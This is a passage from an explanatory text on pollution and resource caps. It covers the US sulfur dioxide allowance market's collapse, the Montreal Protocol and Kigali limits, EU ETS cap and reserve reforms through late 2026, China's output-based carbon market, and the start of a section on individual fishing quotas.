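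A regulator could allow trading and still prevent most of this harm by setting exchange rates between places. In the example, the Pennsylvania company would need five Wyoming allowances to emit one more ton. Those would cost at least $500, so the company would spend $250 to cut the ton instead. Such rates bring back some of the complexity of Crocker's regional permits, and the regulator has to estimate the harm from each source and defend the estimates.

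### How the market collapsed

By the late 1990s, many people in Washington recognised that the danger from fine particles justified much deeper cuts. But Title IV fixed the cap and gave EPA no power to lower it. In 2002 President George W. Bush proposed the Clear Skies Act, which would have tightened the cap, but it failed in committee in March 2005.

EPA then tried to do the same thing by regulation. In May 2005 it issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which covered eastern states whose emissions contributed to unhealthy air. According to Schmalensee and Stavins, power stations in those states would have to surrender three allowances for every ton instead of one. This cut the effective cap by two thirds without changing the number of allowances.

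Allowances banked under the old programme would count under the new rule, so they became more valuable. At EPA's yearly auctions the price rose from $273 in 2004 to $703 in 2005, and later that year the market price passed $1,200. The price also rose because tracks failed on the railways from the Powder River Basin and two hurricanes disrupted gas supplies. It fell just as fast, partly because EPA announced it would re-examine the rule and traders expected lawsuits.

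In 2006 North Carolina, several other states and some utilities sued. The Clean Air Act requires each state to prevent emissions that keep another state from meeting air quality standards. The states argued that unlimited interstate trading conflicted with this duty, because a power station upwind of North Carolina could buy allowances from far away and continue polluting North Carolina's air. Economists criticized ton-for-ton trading for the same reason.

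On 11 July 2008 the federal appeals court in Washington vacated the whole rule, ruling that EPA could not ignore the connection between where pollution starts and where it lands. The price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day. Holders had little basis for claiming that the government had taken their property, because Congress had specified in the 1990 statute that an allowance is not property. In December the court let the rule stand until EPA wrote a replacement, but unlimited interstate trading clearly would not last. Allowances sold for $70 at the 2009 auction, down from $390 a year earlier.

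EPA completed the replacement, the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, in July 2011. It set a cap for each state and allowed only limited trading across state lines. Companies could not use their old allowances to exceed a state's cap, so demand for those allowances almost disappeared. The new rule also went to court, and in January 2012 the judges told EPA to keep the old rule in force during their review. The market still did not recover. At that year's auction, allowances for immediate use cleared at $0.56, and those usable from 2019 at $0.12.

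EPA's *2012 SO2 Allowance Auction* records that the sale of 250,000 allowances raised about $100,000. The winning bidders included economics classes at Bates College and an environmental group at the University of Tampa, which paid $5 each for 200 of the allowances for immediate use. Dales had hoped for purchases like these, but by 2012 they could hardly keep any sulfur out of the air. According to EPA's *SO2 and NOx Emissions, Compliance, and Market Analyses* (2015), power stations emitted 3.3 million tons that year, far below the cap of 8.95 million, so millions of allowances were already surplus.

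Emissions kept falling as the market collapsed because other rules required cuts, but the country lost a low-cost way to decide who should make them. Schmalensee and Stavins trace the collapse to EPA's lack of power to adjust the cap. With that power, EPA would not have needed the Clean Air Interstate Rule to tighten the cap. But each state would still have had a duty to limit pollution reaching its downwind neighbours, and a lower national cap with unlimited trading might not have satisfied that duty.

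### What remains in 2026

The programme still exists, and covered 3,236 units at 1,135 power stations in 2023, according to EPA's *Progress Report* (2024). The successor rule's sulfur dioxide programmes covered 2,041 units, of which 1,640 also had to comply with the original programme. But the original cap no longer limits anyone's emissions. EPA's *Progress Report* (2021) gives emissions of 778,120 tons for 2020 and about 66 million available allowances, enough for some 85 years at that rate. Every facility held enough allowances in 2021, but the surplus made this easy.

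The law still requires a yearly auction, but EPA is not allowed to set a minimum price, according to its instructions to bidders (EPA 2026). In 2023, two bidders bought 73,000 of the 125,000 allowances offered for immediate use, at a clearing price of four cents. On 31 March 2026, EPA offered 125,000 allowances for immediate use and another 125,000 for use from 2033, but nobody bid, according to its *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction*.

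In July 2026 the agency also issued guidance that exempts power stations with no connection to the public grid from the programme. EPA (2026) presented this as a help to data centre developers. The programme applies to facilities that sell electricity or must report to the Department of Energy as generating units, and EPA reasons that these "islanded" stations do neither. The exemption also covers the programme's limits on nitrogen oxides (Chemnick 2026, *EPA excuses data centers from acid rain regs*).

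In a September letter, Earthjustice's *Acid Rain Program and “Islanded” Power Generation Facilities* (2026), two environmental groups asked EPA to withdraw the guidance. They argue that EPA took a narrow definition of an electric utility from a 1990 reporting form, which defines the term only for its own purposes, and that the programme's regulations count anyone who sells electricity. The guidance gives the example of a gas-fired station of about 500 megawatts that would power a neighbouring data centre owned by another company. The station's owner would presumably be selling electricity to the data centre. The dispute matters little for sulfur at present, because gas contains hardly any sulfur and a station inside the programme could buy its allowances for almost nothing.

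## How did the Montreal Protocol divide a global limit?

The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, divides a global limit among countries, whereas the sulfur dioxide programme divided a national limit among companies. Each country must then keep its own companies within its share. The treaty covers gases that destroy the ozone layer in the stratosphere, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and damages crops. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam.

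CFCs stay in the air for decades and, like carbon dioxide, do the same harm wherever they escape, so the treaty avoided the problem of location that helped bring down the sulfur dioxide market. Emissions were harder to measure because the gases leak from a vast number of appliances.

### Counting production instead of leaks

Under the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), countries limit the supply of these gases rather than their emissions. They count what their factories produce, minus whatever they destroy, and they define consumption as

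consumption = production + imports − exports.

Consumption in this sense is the amount that becomes available for use in a country in a given year. A tonne counts in the year a factory makes it, even if it then sits in refrigerators and leaks out twenty years later. A small number of chemical companies made CFCs and sold them by weight, so a government could check their sales and its own customs records without inspecting individual refrigerators. The drawback is that emissions continue after production stops, because gas already in equipment and foam, which researchers call the bank, keeps leaking.

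If every country belongs to the treaty, one country's imports are another's exports, so world consumption equals world production. But a member that sold 100 tonnes to a non-member could subtract them from its own consumption, and no other country would have to count them. Since 1993, members have therefore had to count such exports as their own consumption.

### One country's limit

The treaty weights each gas by its ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a tonne does to the ozone layer compared with a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-11 and CFC-12 have a weight of 1, CFC-113 has 0.8, and halon-1301, a firefighting gas, has 10.

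Suppose that in 1986 a country made 6,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113, imported 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and exported 3,000 tonnes of CFC-11. Its baselines are its weighted production, 6,000 + 0.8 × 5,000 = 10,000 tonnes, and its consumption, 10,000 + 1,000 − 3,000 = 8,000 tonnes.

From July 1989 the country had to keep its yearly production and consumption at or below the baselines. In 1994 the limits fell to 25 per cent of the baselines, or 2,500 tonnes of production and 2,000 tonnes of consumption, and in 1996 they fell to zero. Members could agree to exempt essential uses, and producers could make additional CFCs for developing countries until 2010.

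The country could choose any mixture of CFCs within its limit. The weights worked like exchange rates, so giving up a tonne of CFC-11 made room for 1.25 tonnes of CFC-113. Halons belonged to a separate group with its own limit, so cutting CFCs did not allow the country to make more halons.

The 1987 text would only have halved CFC use by the end of the century. Governments agreed in 1990 to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. They could do this quickly because members can vote to tighten the limits on gases the treaty already covers. The vote needs a two-thirds majority that includes most developing countries and most of the others. The decision binds every member and normally takes effect six months after formal notice. EPA had no comparable power over sulfur dioxide. Adding a new gas to the treaty is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only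 the countries that accept it.

### Developing countries and outsiders

Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person could delay their cuts by ten years. Their baseline was their average consumption in 1995–97, capped at 0.3 kilograms per person. The cap limited the usual incentive to inflate a baseline, since a country of 50 million people could never claim more than 15,000 tonnes.

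Richer members also pay into a Multilateral Fund, in proportions based on their United Nations contributions. The fund covers the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, such as the extra cost of converting a refrigerator factory to another gas. A developing country that cannot comply because the money or technology has not arrived may notify the other members. They then suspend the non-compliance procedure until they have met to discuss the notification.

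Poor countries thus had a reason to join, and the trade rules discouraged all countries from staying out. Members banned imports of CFCs and halons from non-members in 1990 and exports to them in 1993. They later extended the import ban to products containing the gases, including refrigerators, car air conditioners and fire extinguishers. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it complied with the limits. Border charges on carbon follow a similar logic.

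In the earlier example of 1,000 people sharing the air, nobody could gain by stopping alone. The trade bans change that incentive, because a country that stays out loses suppliers and customers, and loses more as other countries join. Every country has now ratified the treaty, but it is hard to say how much the bans contributed, since the fund and affordable substitutes also encouraged countries to join.

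### Transfers between countries and companies

The treaty allows some trade in the limits. Under the original text on the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's website, a country could transfer production only if it had made less than 25,000 tonnes in 1986. Today any member may transfer part of its production limit to another, provided their combined production stays within their combined limits and both notify the treaty's secretariat. If one country may produce 2,500 tonnes and its neighbour 1,000, the neighbour can make all 3,500 and the first country can close its factory. Such transfers became more useful as the limits fell and factories ran further below capacity.

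Countries could not trade their CFC consumption limits in this way, so each had to cut its own use. The exception is the European Union, whose members may meet their consumption limits jointly.

Governments also had to pass the limits on to companies. In the United States, EPA issued rules in 1988 that gave companies free allowances in proportion to the CFCs they had made or imported in 1986. The system copied the treaty's formula, so making a kilogram of CFCs used up a production allowance and a consumption allowance, importing one used up only a consumption allowance, and an exporter could claim a consumption allowance back. As the limits fell, CFC prices rose, which would have given the holders of free allowances a windfall. Congress recovered part of it with a tax that began in 1990 at $1.37 per pound of CFC-11.

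The EU gave producers and importers quotas. It now does the same for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses. Since 2025, companies have had to pay €3 for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent in their HFC quota.

### The return of CFC-11

By 2010 the limit on CFC-11 was zero everywhere, apart from exempted uses. Scientists could check this independently of what governments reported, because they measure the gas in the air. If *B* is the amount in the atmosphere and τ is its average lifetime there, yearly emissions are

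*E* = d*B*/d*t* + *B*/τ.

Suppose the atmosphere holds 5.5 million tonnes and the lifetime is 55 years, which is close to the real figures. Natural processes then destroy about 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, someone must have emitted about 50,000 tonnes that year.

In 2018 the atmospheric chemist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 at remote measuring stations had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012, then only about half as fast. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Changes in the circulation of the stratosphere could also slow the decline, and using more detailed models, the team estimated that the rise might be as little as half that size. But the difference in concentration between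 the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a new source in the north.

In a 2019 *Nature* paper, Matthew Rigby and colleagues looked for the source. They used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the concentration jumps when the wind blows from a polluted area, and traced the air back to its origin with weather models. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The rest may have come from places too far from any station for their emissions to be detected.

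Two papers in 2021 reported that the rise in CFC-11 emissions had reversed. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000, roughly the average for 2008–12, and much of the fall was in eastern China. The monitoring had worked, though it took several years to find the problem and never fully accounted for it. It also didn't measure production directly. Foam traps most of the CFC-11 that goes into it, so the unreported factories had probably made much more than had escaped by then.

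Illegal production was still a small part of the damage. Between the official assessments of 2006 and 2022, the expected date for ozone-depleting gases to return to their 1980 level moved from 2049 to 2066. According to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*, some of this delay came from better estimates of how long the gases last, and some from higher emissions than expected, including leaks from old equipment and emissions of lawfully produced gases.

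### The feedstock exemption

Some of that lawful production is feedstock, meaning a chemical that a factory converts into another one. The original definition of production included feedstock, but members exempted it in 1990, reasoning that a chemical that no longer exists cannot harm the ozone layer. Their technical advisers estimated that well-run plants leaked only 0.5 per cent of what they produced, and they expected feedstock use to decline.

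Both expectations were wrong. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, report that feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. They estimate typical leakage at 3.6 per cent, with 2.5 points escaping during production, 0.5 during distribution and 0.6 during conversion. Together these changes imply leaks about 19 times as large as a 0.5 per cent rate would have produced in 2000. The rate is 4.3 per cent for carbon tetrachloride, the largest contributor to the expected ozone damage. Researchers had raised that figure because atmospheric measurements implied emissions of tens of thousands of tonnes a year that they could not otherwise explain.

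The study projects that if current leakage rates continue, ozone-depleting gases over the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level in 2073, with a range of 2072 to 2077. They would return to that level in 2066 if leakage fell immediately to 0.5 per cent, and in 2065 if there were no leaks. Bringing ordinary plants up to the standard of well-run ones would therefore avoid about seven of the eight years of delay. These dates depend on guesses about demand, such as that carbon tetrachloride production will grow by 4 per cent a year until 2034 and then level off.

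Much of the growth comes from making substitutes for gases the treaty restricts. In Eos' *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected*, Luke Western compares this to charging an electric car with electricity from fossil fuels. Plastics, including one used in car batteries, are another cause.

Countries must report how much feedstock they use, but the treaty does not generally require them to report how much escapes. The treaty limits production instead of emissions because the two were supposed to move together, but for feedstock they do not. An EU rule quoted by EFCTC, a European industry group, requires companies to report emissions as well.

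### The Kigali Amendment

HFCs do not destroy ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. At a 2016 meeting in Kigali, members agreed to limit them too, weighting each gas by its warming effect over a century instead of its effect on ozone. A tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a tonne of HFC-32 as 675, so giving up one tonne of HFC-134a allows about 2.1 tonnes of HFC-32 under the same limit.

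| Countries | Baseline years | First limit | Later limits | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–13 | 90% from 2019 | 60% from 2024, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034 | 15% from 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2020–22 | 100% from 2024 | 90% from 2029, 70% from 2035, 50% from 2040 | 20% from 2045 |
| Developing countries with a later start, including India | 2024–26 | 100% from 2028 | 90% from 2032, 80% from 2037, 70% from 2042 | 15% from 2047 |

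Each baseline also includes part of a country's earlier allowance for hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which many HFCs replaced. The amendment has a separate rule for HFC-23, a by-product with 14,800 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. Factories must destroy it as far as practicable, and countries must report emissions from each plant. Some factories had previously earned offset credits for destroying it.

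The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reported that 164 parties had ratified the amendment by September 2025, and it expects the amendment to prevent up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

### Is the ozone layer recovering?

According to the latest complete official assessment, from 2022, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The dates in the feedstock study, 2066 and 2073, are for the gases that destroy ozone, not for ozone itself. The next full assessment is due by 31 December 2026, according to a timetable published by NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency.

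The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, reaching 10.5 million square miles on 18 September. Scientists at NOAA and NASA attribute its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates cold Antarctic air. NASA's Paul Newman, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting gases were still at their 2000 peak.

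### A limit of zero or a lasting share

The CFC limits were easier to agree on than a permanent division of the atmosphere would have been. Baselines from past use favoured the countries that had polluted most, but only until the limits reached zero. Suppose two countries of equal population had baselines of 8,000 and 1,000 tonnes. Under a full phase-out, they end up with equal rights. If the limits had stopped at 15 per cent of baseline, the first country could have used 1,200 tonnes a year indefinitely and the second only 150, and the second might reasonably have refused to sign.

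A limit of zero can also be set without estimating what nature can sustain. An AI that received an order to make CFC-11 for foam would not have to know how much others had made to tell that the order exceeded the limit. New emissions are easier to recognise as violations, although some may be leaks from old foam or exempt feedstock.

The Kigali limits stop at 15 or 20 per cent of baseline, so countries keep lasting shares based on past use unless members vote to tighten the limits. Fish and river water also require lasting shares, because fishing and irrigation are meant to continue. The authority has to keep re-estimating the sustainable total, and holders have to accept that some of them will always have more than others.

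## Who decides the cap in the EU Emissions Trading System?

The EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) sets a common limit on emissions from companies in 30 countries, the EU's 27 members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. When it began in 2005, each government set the limit for its own companies. The EU later took this power away because the results were poor.

According to A&O Shearman's *The Revision Of The EU Emissions Trading System* (2026), the system covers electricity and heat generation, heavy industry, commercial aviation and, since 2024, shipping. Together these produce about 40 per cent of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions. An allowance covers one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an amount of another gas with the same warming effect.

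A factory measures its emissions over a calendar year, has an independent verifier check the figure, reports it by 31 March and surrenders allowances by 30 September. If it surrenders too few, its owner pays €100 per missing tonne, adjusted for inflation since 2013, and still owes the allowances. Power stations buy most of their allowances at auction. Industrial plants get many of theirs free, based on benchmarks. According to SteelOrbis' *European Commission*, these reflect the average emissions intensity of the most efficient tenth of plants making a product.

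### When governments set their own totals

In the trial phase, from 2005 to 2007, each government planned how many allowances to give its own companies, and the Commission, the EU's executive, reviewed the plan. Governments had a reason to be generous. At a price of €20, an extra million allowances were worth €20 million to a country's companies, while the resulting fall in the price was spread over the whole EU. Governments also had little data and relied heavily on companies' estimates of their past emissions.

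The first verified emissions figures came out in spring 2006. Companies had emitted about 4 per cent less in 2005 than their allowances permitted, and within days the price of an allowance fell from about €30 to roughly half that. Companies could not bank these allowances for use after 2007, so once it was clear that there were enough for all three years, the price kept falling, reaching a few cents during 2007.

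A surplus of allowances can arise because companies cut emissions or because governments issued too many allowances. The economists Denny Ellerman and Barbara Buchner estimated in 2008 that companies had cut perhaps 50 to 100 million tonnes a year, but they also concluded that some governments had issued too many.

The Commission cut the totals that governments proposed for 2008–12 by about a tenth. Poland and Estonia sued, and in 2009 an EU court ruled that the Commission had no power to substitute its own figure. By then the EU had passed a law replacing the national totals with a single cap from 2013.

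Today the Commission proposes how fast the cap should fall, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must both agree. Individual countries can be outvoted in the Council. Poland challenged several climate laws, arguing that they were essentially taxes or interfered with its choice of energy sources and so needed every government's consent. That would have let a single government block such laws. According to *Průmysl dostane více emisních povolenek zdarma*, in the Czech newsletter Dekarbo update, the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument in seven cases on 12 November 2026, including one about ETS2, a separate market for road and heating fuels.

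### How fast the cap falls

The law lowers the cap by 4.3 per cent a year from 2024 to 2027 and by 4.4 per cent a year from 2028. These percentages apply to a fixed amount, based on the average number of allowances per year in 2008–12, rather than to the previous year's cap, so the cap falls by the same number of tonnes each year until the percentage changes.

Suppose the fixed amount is 2,000 million allowances and the cap in 2024 is 1,400 million, both close to the real figures. The cap falls by 86 million a year (4.3 per cent of the fixed amount) to 1,142 million in 2027, then by 88 million a year (4.4 per cent) to 878 million in 2030. The cut in 2025 is 6 per cent of the previous year's cap, and the cut in 2031 would be 10 per cent. If the cuts continued, the cap would reach zero in 2040. If the 4.3 and 4.4 per cent applied to the previous year's cap instead, about 680 million allowances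 would remain in 2040 and the cap would never reach zero.

### The surplus and the reserve

Governments and the Commission had set the totals for 2008–12 before the financial crisis. Factories then produced less and needed fewer allowances. Companies could also use credits from projects abroad, which covered about 1.6 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2020, according to A&O Shearman. By 2013 companies held about 2 billion spare allowances, more than a year's emissions, and the price was around €5. The price stayed above zero because companies could now bank allowances and expected to need them eventually.

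The EU responded with the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019. Each year the Commission counts the allowances in circulation, which are roughly the unused ones in companies' accounts. The reserve then takes allowances out of future auctions or adds some, according to fixed rules:

| Allowances in circulation | What the reserve does | What happens to one more banked allowance |
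|---|---|---|
| Below 400 million | Releases 100 million | It stays in circulation |
| 400 to 833 million | Nothing | It stays in circulation |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Takes in everything above 833 million | The reserve takes in one more |
| Above 1,096 million | Takes in 24 per cent of the total | The reserve takes in 0.24 more that year |

At the end of 2024 there were about 1,148 million allowances in circulation, so the reserve took in 24 per cent of them, or about 276 million. Since 2024, any allowances the reserve holds above 400 million have been cancelled. Cancellation began in 2023 under a different threshold and had removed 3.2 billion allowances by the end of 2024, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). That is more than twice the cap for 2024.

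Parliament and the Council set the cap in law, but a formula determines how many allowances companies can ever use, based mainly on how many they have banked.

### What happens when one user saves a tonne?

Under a fixed cap, cutting emissions by a tonne in one place does not reduce the total. Suppose a government pays a coal-fired power station to close, which cuts the station's emissions by 10 million tonnes. The owner no longer needs 10 million allowances, so other companies buy them and emit the same amount. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing emissions down in one place makes them rise in another.

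The economist Grischa Perino argued in a 2018 article in *Nature Climate Change* that the reserve had temporarily punctured the waterbed. If the station closes while 1,200 million allowances are in circulation, the total rises to 1,210 million. The reserve takes in 24 per cent of the extra 10 million in the first year and 24 per cent of the remainder in each later year, so after three years it has absorbed 5.6 million. If it already holds more than 400 million, the rules cancel those 5.6 million and nobody can use them to cover emissions. The other 4.4 million remain available.

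A 2023 reform added a band from 833 to 1,096 million allowances in circulation, where the effect is stronger. If a closure frees 10 million allowances when 1,000 million are in circulation, the reserve absorbs all 10 million and the saving is permanent. Below 833 million, the reserve absorbs none of them, so the waterbed effect returns and total emissions do not fall. How much a closure reduces total emissions therefore depends on how many allowances other participants have banked.

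A climate policy announced long in advance can increase total emissions. Reyer Gerlagh, Roweno Heijmans and Knut Einar Rosendahl examined this effect in a 2021 article. If companies learn that many coal plants will close in 2035, they expect allowances to be cheap then, so they bank fewer and emit more now. The Market Stability Reserve therefore absorbs fewer allowances, and fewer are cancelled. By 2035 the reserve may have stopped absorbing any, so the closures themselves would not lead to more cancellations.

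### Has the system reduced emissions?

By 2025, emissions from the sectors in the system were less than half their 2005 level. Industrial emissions fell by 3.3 per cent in 2025, and steel, cement and chemicals were among the main contributors to the fall. But recessions, subsidies for wind and solar power, and changes in fuel prices would have lowered emissions anyway, so researchers have to estimate what emissions would have been without the system.

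Jonathan Colmer, Ralf Martin, Mirabelle Muûls and Ulrich Wagner used official data on French manufacturers to match regulated companies with unregulated ones that had looked similar before 2005, and compared how their emissions changed afterwards. They could do this because the system covers only plants above certain sizes, so similar companies can be treated differently. The system reduced the regulated companies' emissions by 14 to 16 per cent on average, and they detected no fall in the companies' economic activity. The companies had mostly invested in cleaner production. This is probably the most convincing of the studies, though it covers one country, ends in 2012 and leaves out power stations, which make many of the largest cuts.

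Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin (2020) used emissions from unregulated sectors across the EU to estimate what regulated sectors would have emitted without carbon trading, and checked that the estimate fitted the years before the system began. They found that the system cut emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, which was 3.8 per cent of total emissions, or roughly 7 per cent of what the regulated companies emitted. They suggest that companies reduced their emissions despite low prices because they expected allowances to become scarce. The method may wrongly attribute the effect of renewable energy subsidies, which mostly affected the power sector, to the system.

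A 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Communications*, by Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues, combined 80 evaluations of 21 carbon pricing schemes. At least 17 of the schemes had reduced emissions, by 5 to 21 per cent. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results lowered the range to 4–15 per cent. The carbon price explained little of the difference in how much the schemes reduced emissions.

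These findings are strong evidence that the EU system had some effect, even in its years of surplus. They are a weaker guide to its effect now, because most of the evidence comes from years when allowances were cheap. Importers of steel, cement and some other goods now have to buy certificates whose price is based on the allowance price. A certificate for the third quarter of 2026 cost €82.32, according to a headline published alongside Kefeli's *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold* (2026).

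### Should the reserve stop cancelling allowances?

On 1 April 2026 the Commission proposed that the reserve stop cancelling allowances and keep them all. It argued that the reserve had dealt with the old surplus, and that a larger buffer would help when the shrinking cap made allowances scarce. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* reports that the Commission also presented the change as a response to high and volatile energy prices.

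This would have restored the waterbed effect, though with a long delay. A tonne saved in 2027 would still put allowances into the reserve, but the reserve could release them in the 2040s for someone else to use.

Parliament and the Council rejected that version. On 20 October they agreed to keep cancellation but raise the threshold from 400 million to 700 million allowances. Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, and only the Council's formal adoption remained, according to Adnkronos' *Ets, l'Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*. The compromise weakens the cap much less than the original proposal. It could allow a one-time addition of up to 300 million tonnes of emissions as the reserve fills to the new threshold. After that, further allowances the reserve absorbs are cancelled as before. The two institutions also agreed to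 consider lowering the threshold gradually in the wider reform.

### A slower decline after 2030

The Commission proposed that wider reform on 17 July 2026. It would cut the cap by 3.7 per cent of the fixed amount a year from 2031 to 2035, and by 1.7 per cent from 2036 to 2040. The slower rate after 2035 assumes that the EU buys emission reductions abroad. If the Commission reports by January 2033 that good, affordable credits are not available, the rate would be 2.7 per cent. Continuing the earlier example, in millions of allowances:

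| Annual decline after 2030 | Cap in 2030 | Cap in 2035 | Cap in 2040 | Total for 2031–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 per cent throughout | 878 | 438 | 0 | 3,900 |
| 3.7 per cent, then 1.7 | 878 | 508 | 338 | 5,300 |
| 3.7 per cent, then 2.7 | 878 | 508 | 238 | 5,000 |

The table leaves out up to 250 million allowances that the Commission would add to match carbon dioxide that companies remove from the air and store permanently.

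The Commission's main reason is that the present rate would take the cap to zero around 2040, faster than the EU's climate target requires. The target is to cut net emissions by 90 per cent from their 1990 level by 2040, which leaves room for some emissions from industries that are hard to clean up. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026), Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the reform would bring relief to industry while supporting the clean transition.

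The reserve would take in 12 per cent of circulating allowances instead of 24. In the power station example, it would absorb 3.2 million of the extra 10 million allowances over three years instead of 5.6 million. The Commission reasons that a smaller market needs to keep more of its allowances in circulation. The 2023 reform kept the 24 per cent rate only until 2030, so the dispute is partly about whether to extend that rate.

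Free allowances would continue after 2030, and industries facing competition from imports under the carbon border charge would keep some until 2038. But companies would have to invest the value of their free allowances in cutting emissions within the EU. According to Mondaq, a company would get 80 per cent of its five-year allocation once the authorities approved its investment plan, and the rest after carrying it out.

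EEB's *Commission caves to industrial laggards, weakening EU carbon market* (2026) gives the environmental groups' case against the reform. The EEB, a network of such groups, expects the reform to add hundreds of millions of tonnes of emissions. If the EU still meets its overall target, other parts of the economy will have to make deeper cuts, many of them falling more directly on households. The EEB also objects that the reform penalises companies that have already invested in clean production in expectation of a high carbon price. Dozens of investment organisations, quoted by Carbon Brief, made the related point that "policy stability is the cheapest investment stimulus available to the EU".

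That objection is strong because companies relied on the existing rules when they banked allowances and built plants. But the Commission is right that a cap of zero in 2040 would be stricter than a 90 per cent target. Someone who thinks the target is too weak should probably argue for changing it, since the cap is supposed to implement the target.

### Negotiations in December 2026

Peter Liese, the German conservative who is Parliament's lead negotiator on the reform, published a preliminary draft on 11 September. In *EU ETS amendments*, a summary of the campaign group Sandbag's position, Neder (2026) criticises both his draft and the Commission's proposal, saying they would increase free allocation and lower ambition.

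Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings until the end of the year, sent governments a compromise on 29 November. It would remove the duty to invest for companies that receive fewer than 20,000 free allowances a year, about 30 per cent of the total. Governments would have to spend 40 per cent of their revenue from the system on cleaning up industry, instead of the 50 per cent the Commission wanted. The Armenian news site mitk.am reported these details in *ԵՄ երկրները մինչև Սուրբ ծնունդ մոտենում են ածխածնային շուկայի վերափոխմանը* (2026).

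The draft leaves environment ministers, who meet from 11 December, to decide the hardest question, which is when industry must reach net-zero emissions. Parliament is due to vote on Liese's draft in mid-December, and both sides hope for a final agreement in early 2027.

ETS2, the fuel market due to start in 2028, could still disrupt the talks, although the Commission left it out of the reform. Poland, Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia oppose it because many of their poorer households heat with coal. In November they warned of an additional burden of tens of billions of euros, according to *У ЄС планують у грудні досягти згоди щодо викидів вуглецю* (2026) in the Ukrainian outlet Європейська правда. Germany, whose citizens already pay €65 a tonne on such fuels, wants the market to start on time.

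Smaller decisions keep changing who benefits from the system. In November, Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to give energy-intensive industries about 121 million free allowances between 2026 and 2030. The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* reports that industry and some governments had complained after updated benchmarks reduced free allocation.

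### China's total follows output

China's national market began trading in 2021 with power stations, and in 2025 the government extended it to steel, cement and aluminium. It covers several times as many tonnes of emissions as the EU system but has had no fixed total. The government gives each plant free allowances equal to its current output times a benchmark.

Suppose the benchmark is 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and two power stations generate a million megawatt-hours each, one emitting 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour and the other 0.7. Together they receive 1.6 million allowances, exactly enough to cover their emissions. If both then generate 50 per cent more electricity, their emissions and their allowances both rise to 2.4 million. In either case, both stations comply fully after trading. The scheme rewards cleaner generation but does not limit total emissions, which have risen as power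 stations have generated more.

One advantage of an output-based total is that the number of allowances falls when production falls, so a recession does not leave behind a surplus like the one the EU built up after 2008. In August 2025 the Chinese leadership announced that it would introduce absolute caps from 2027, starting with industries whose emissions are fairly stable, and would base the market on such caps by 2030. The government will then have to set totals before it knows how much its factories and power stations will produce, as the EU did before the financial crisis.

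## Do individual fishing quotas protect fish?

A catch limit for a whole fleet can protect the fish and still waste much of their value. Suppose a stock can sustain a catch of 10,000 tonnes this season, and the authority closes the fishery once the fleet has landed that much. If 100 boats each catch 10 tonnes a day, the season lasts 10 days and each boat lands 100 tonnes. Then one owner buys equipment that doubles the boat's daily catch.

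| Who has the new equipment | Fleet's catch per day | Length of season | Catch of the first boat to upgrade | Catch of each other boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 tonnes | 10 days | 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| One boat | 1,010 tonnes | 9.9 days | 198 tonnes | 99 tonnes |
| Every boat | 2,000 tonnes | 5 days | 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes |

The first owner to buy the equipment gains at the others' expense, so they buy it too. In the end everyone has paid for it and lands the same 100 tonnes as before. Economists call this the race to fish. According to Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith in *Slowing the race to fish*, it also leads crews to take more risks at sea and brings so much fish to market at once that some of it has to go into cheap frozen or canned products. The race can also push the catch over the limit. When the fleet lands 2,000 tonnes a day, closing the season one day late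 means exceeding the limit by a fifth.

### A share of the catch

An individual transferable quota is a tradable percentage of the total allowable catch. If the total is 10,000 tonnes, an owner with a 1 per cent quota may land 100 tonnes. Faster equipment does not raise that limit, so the owner can wait for good weather and good prices.

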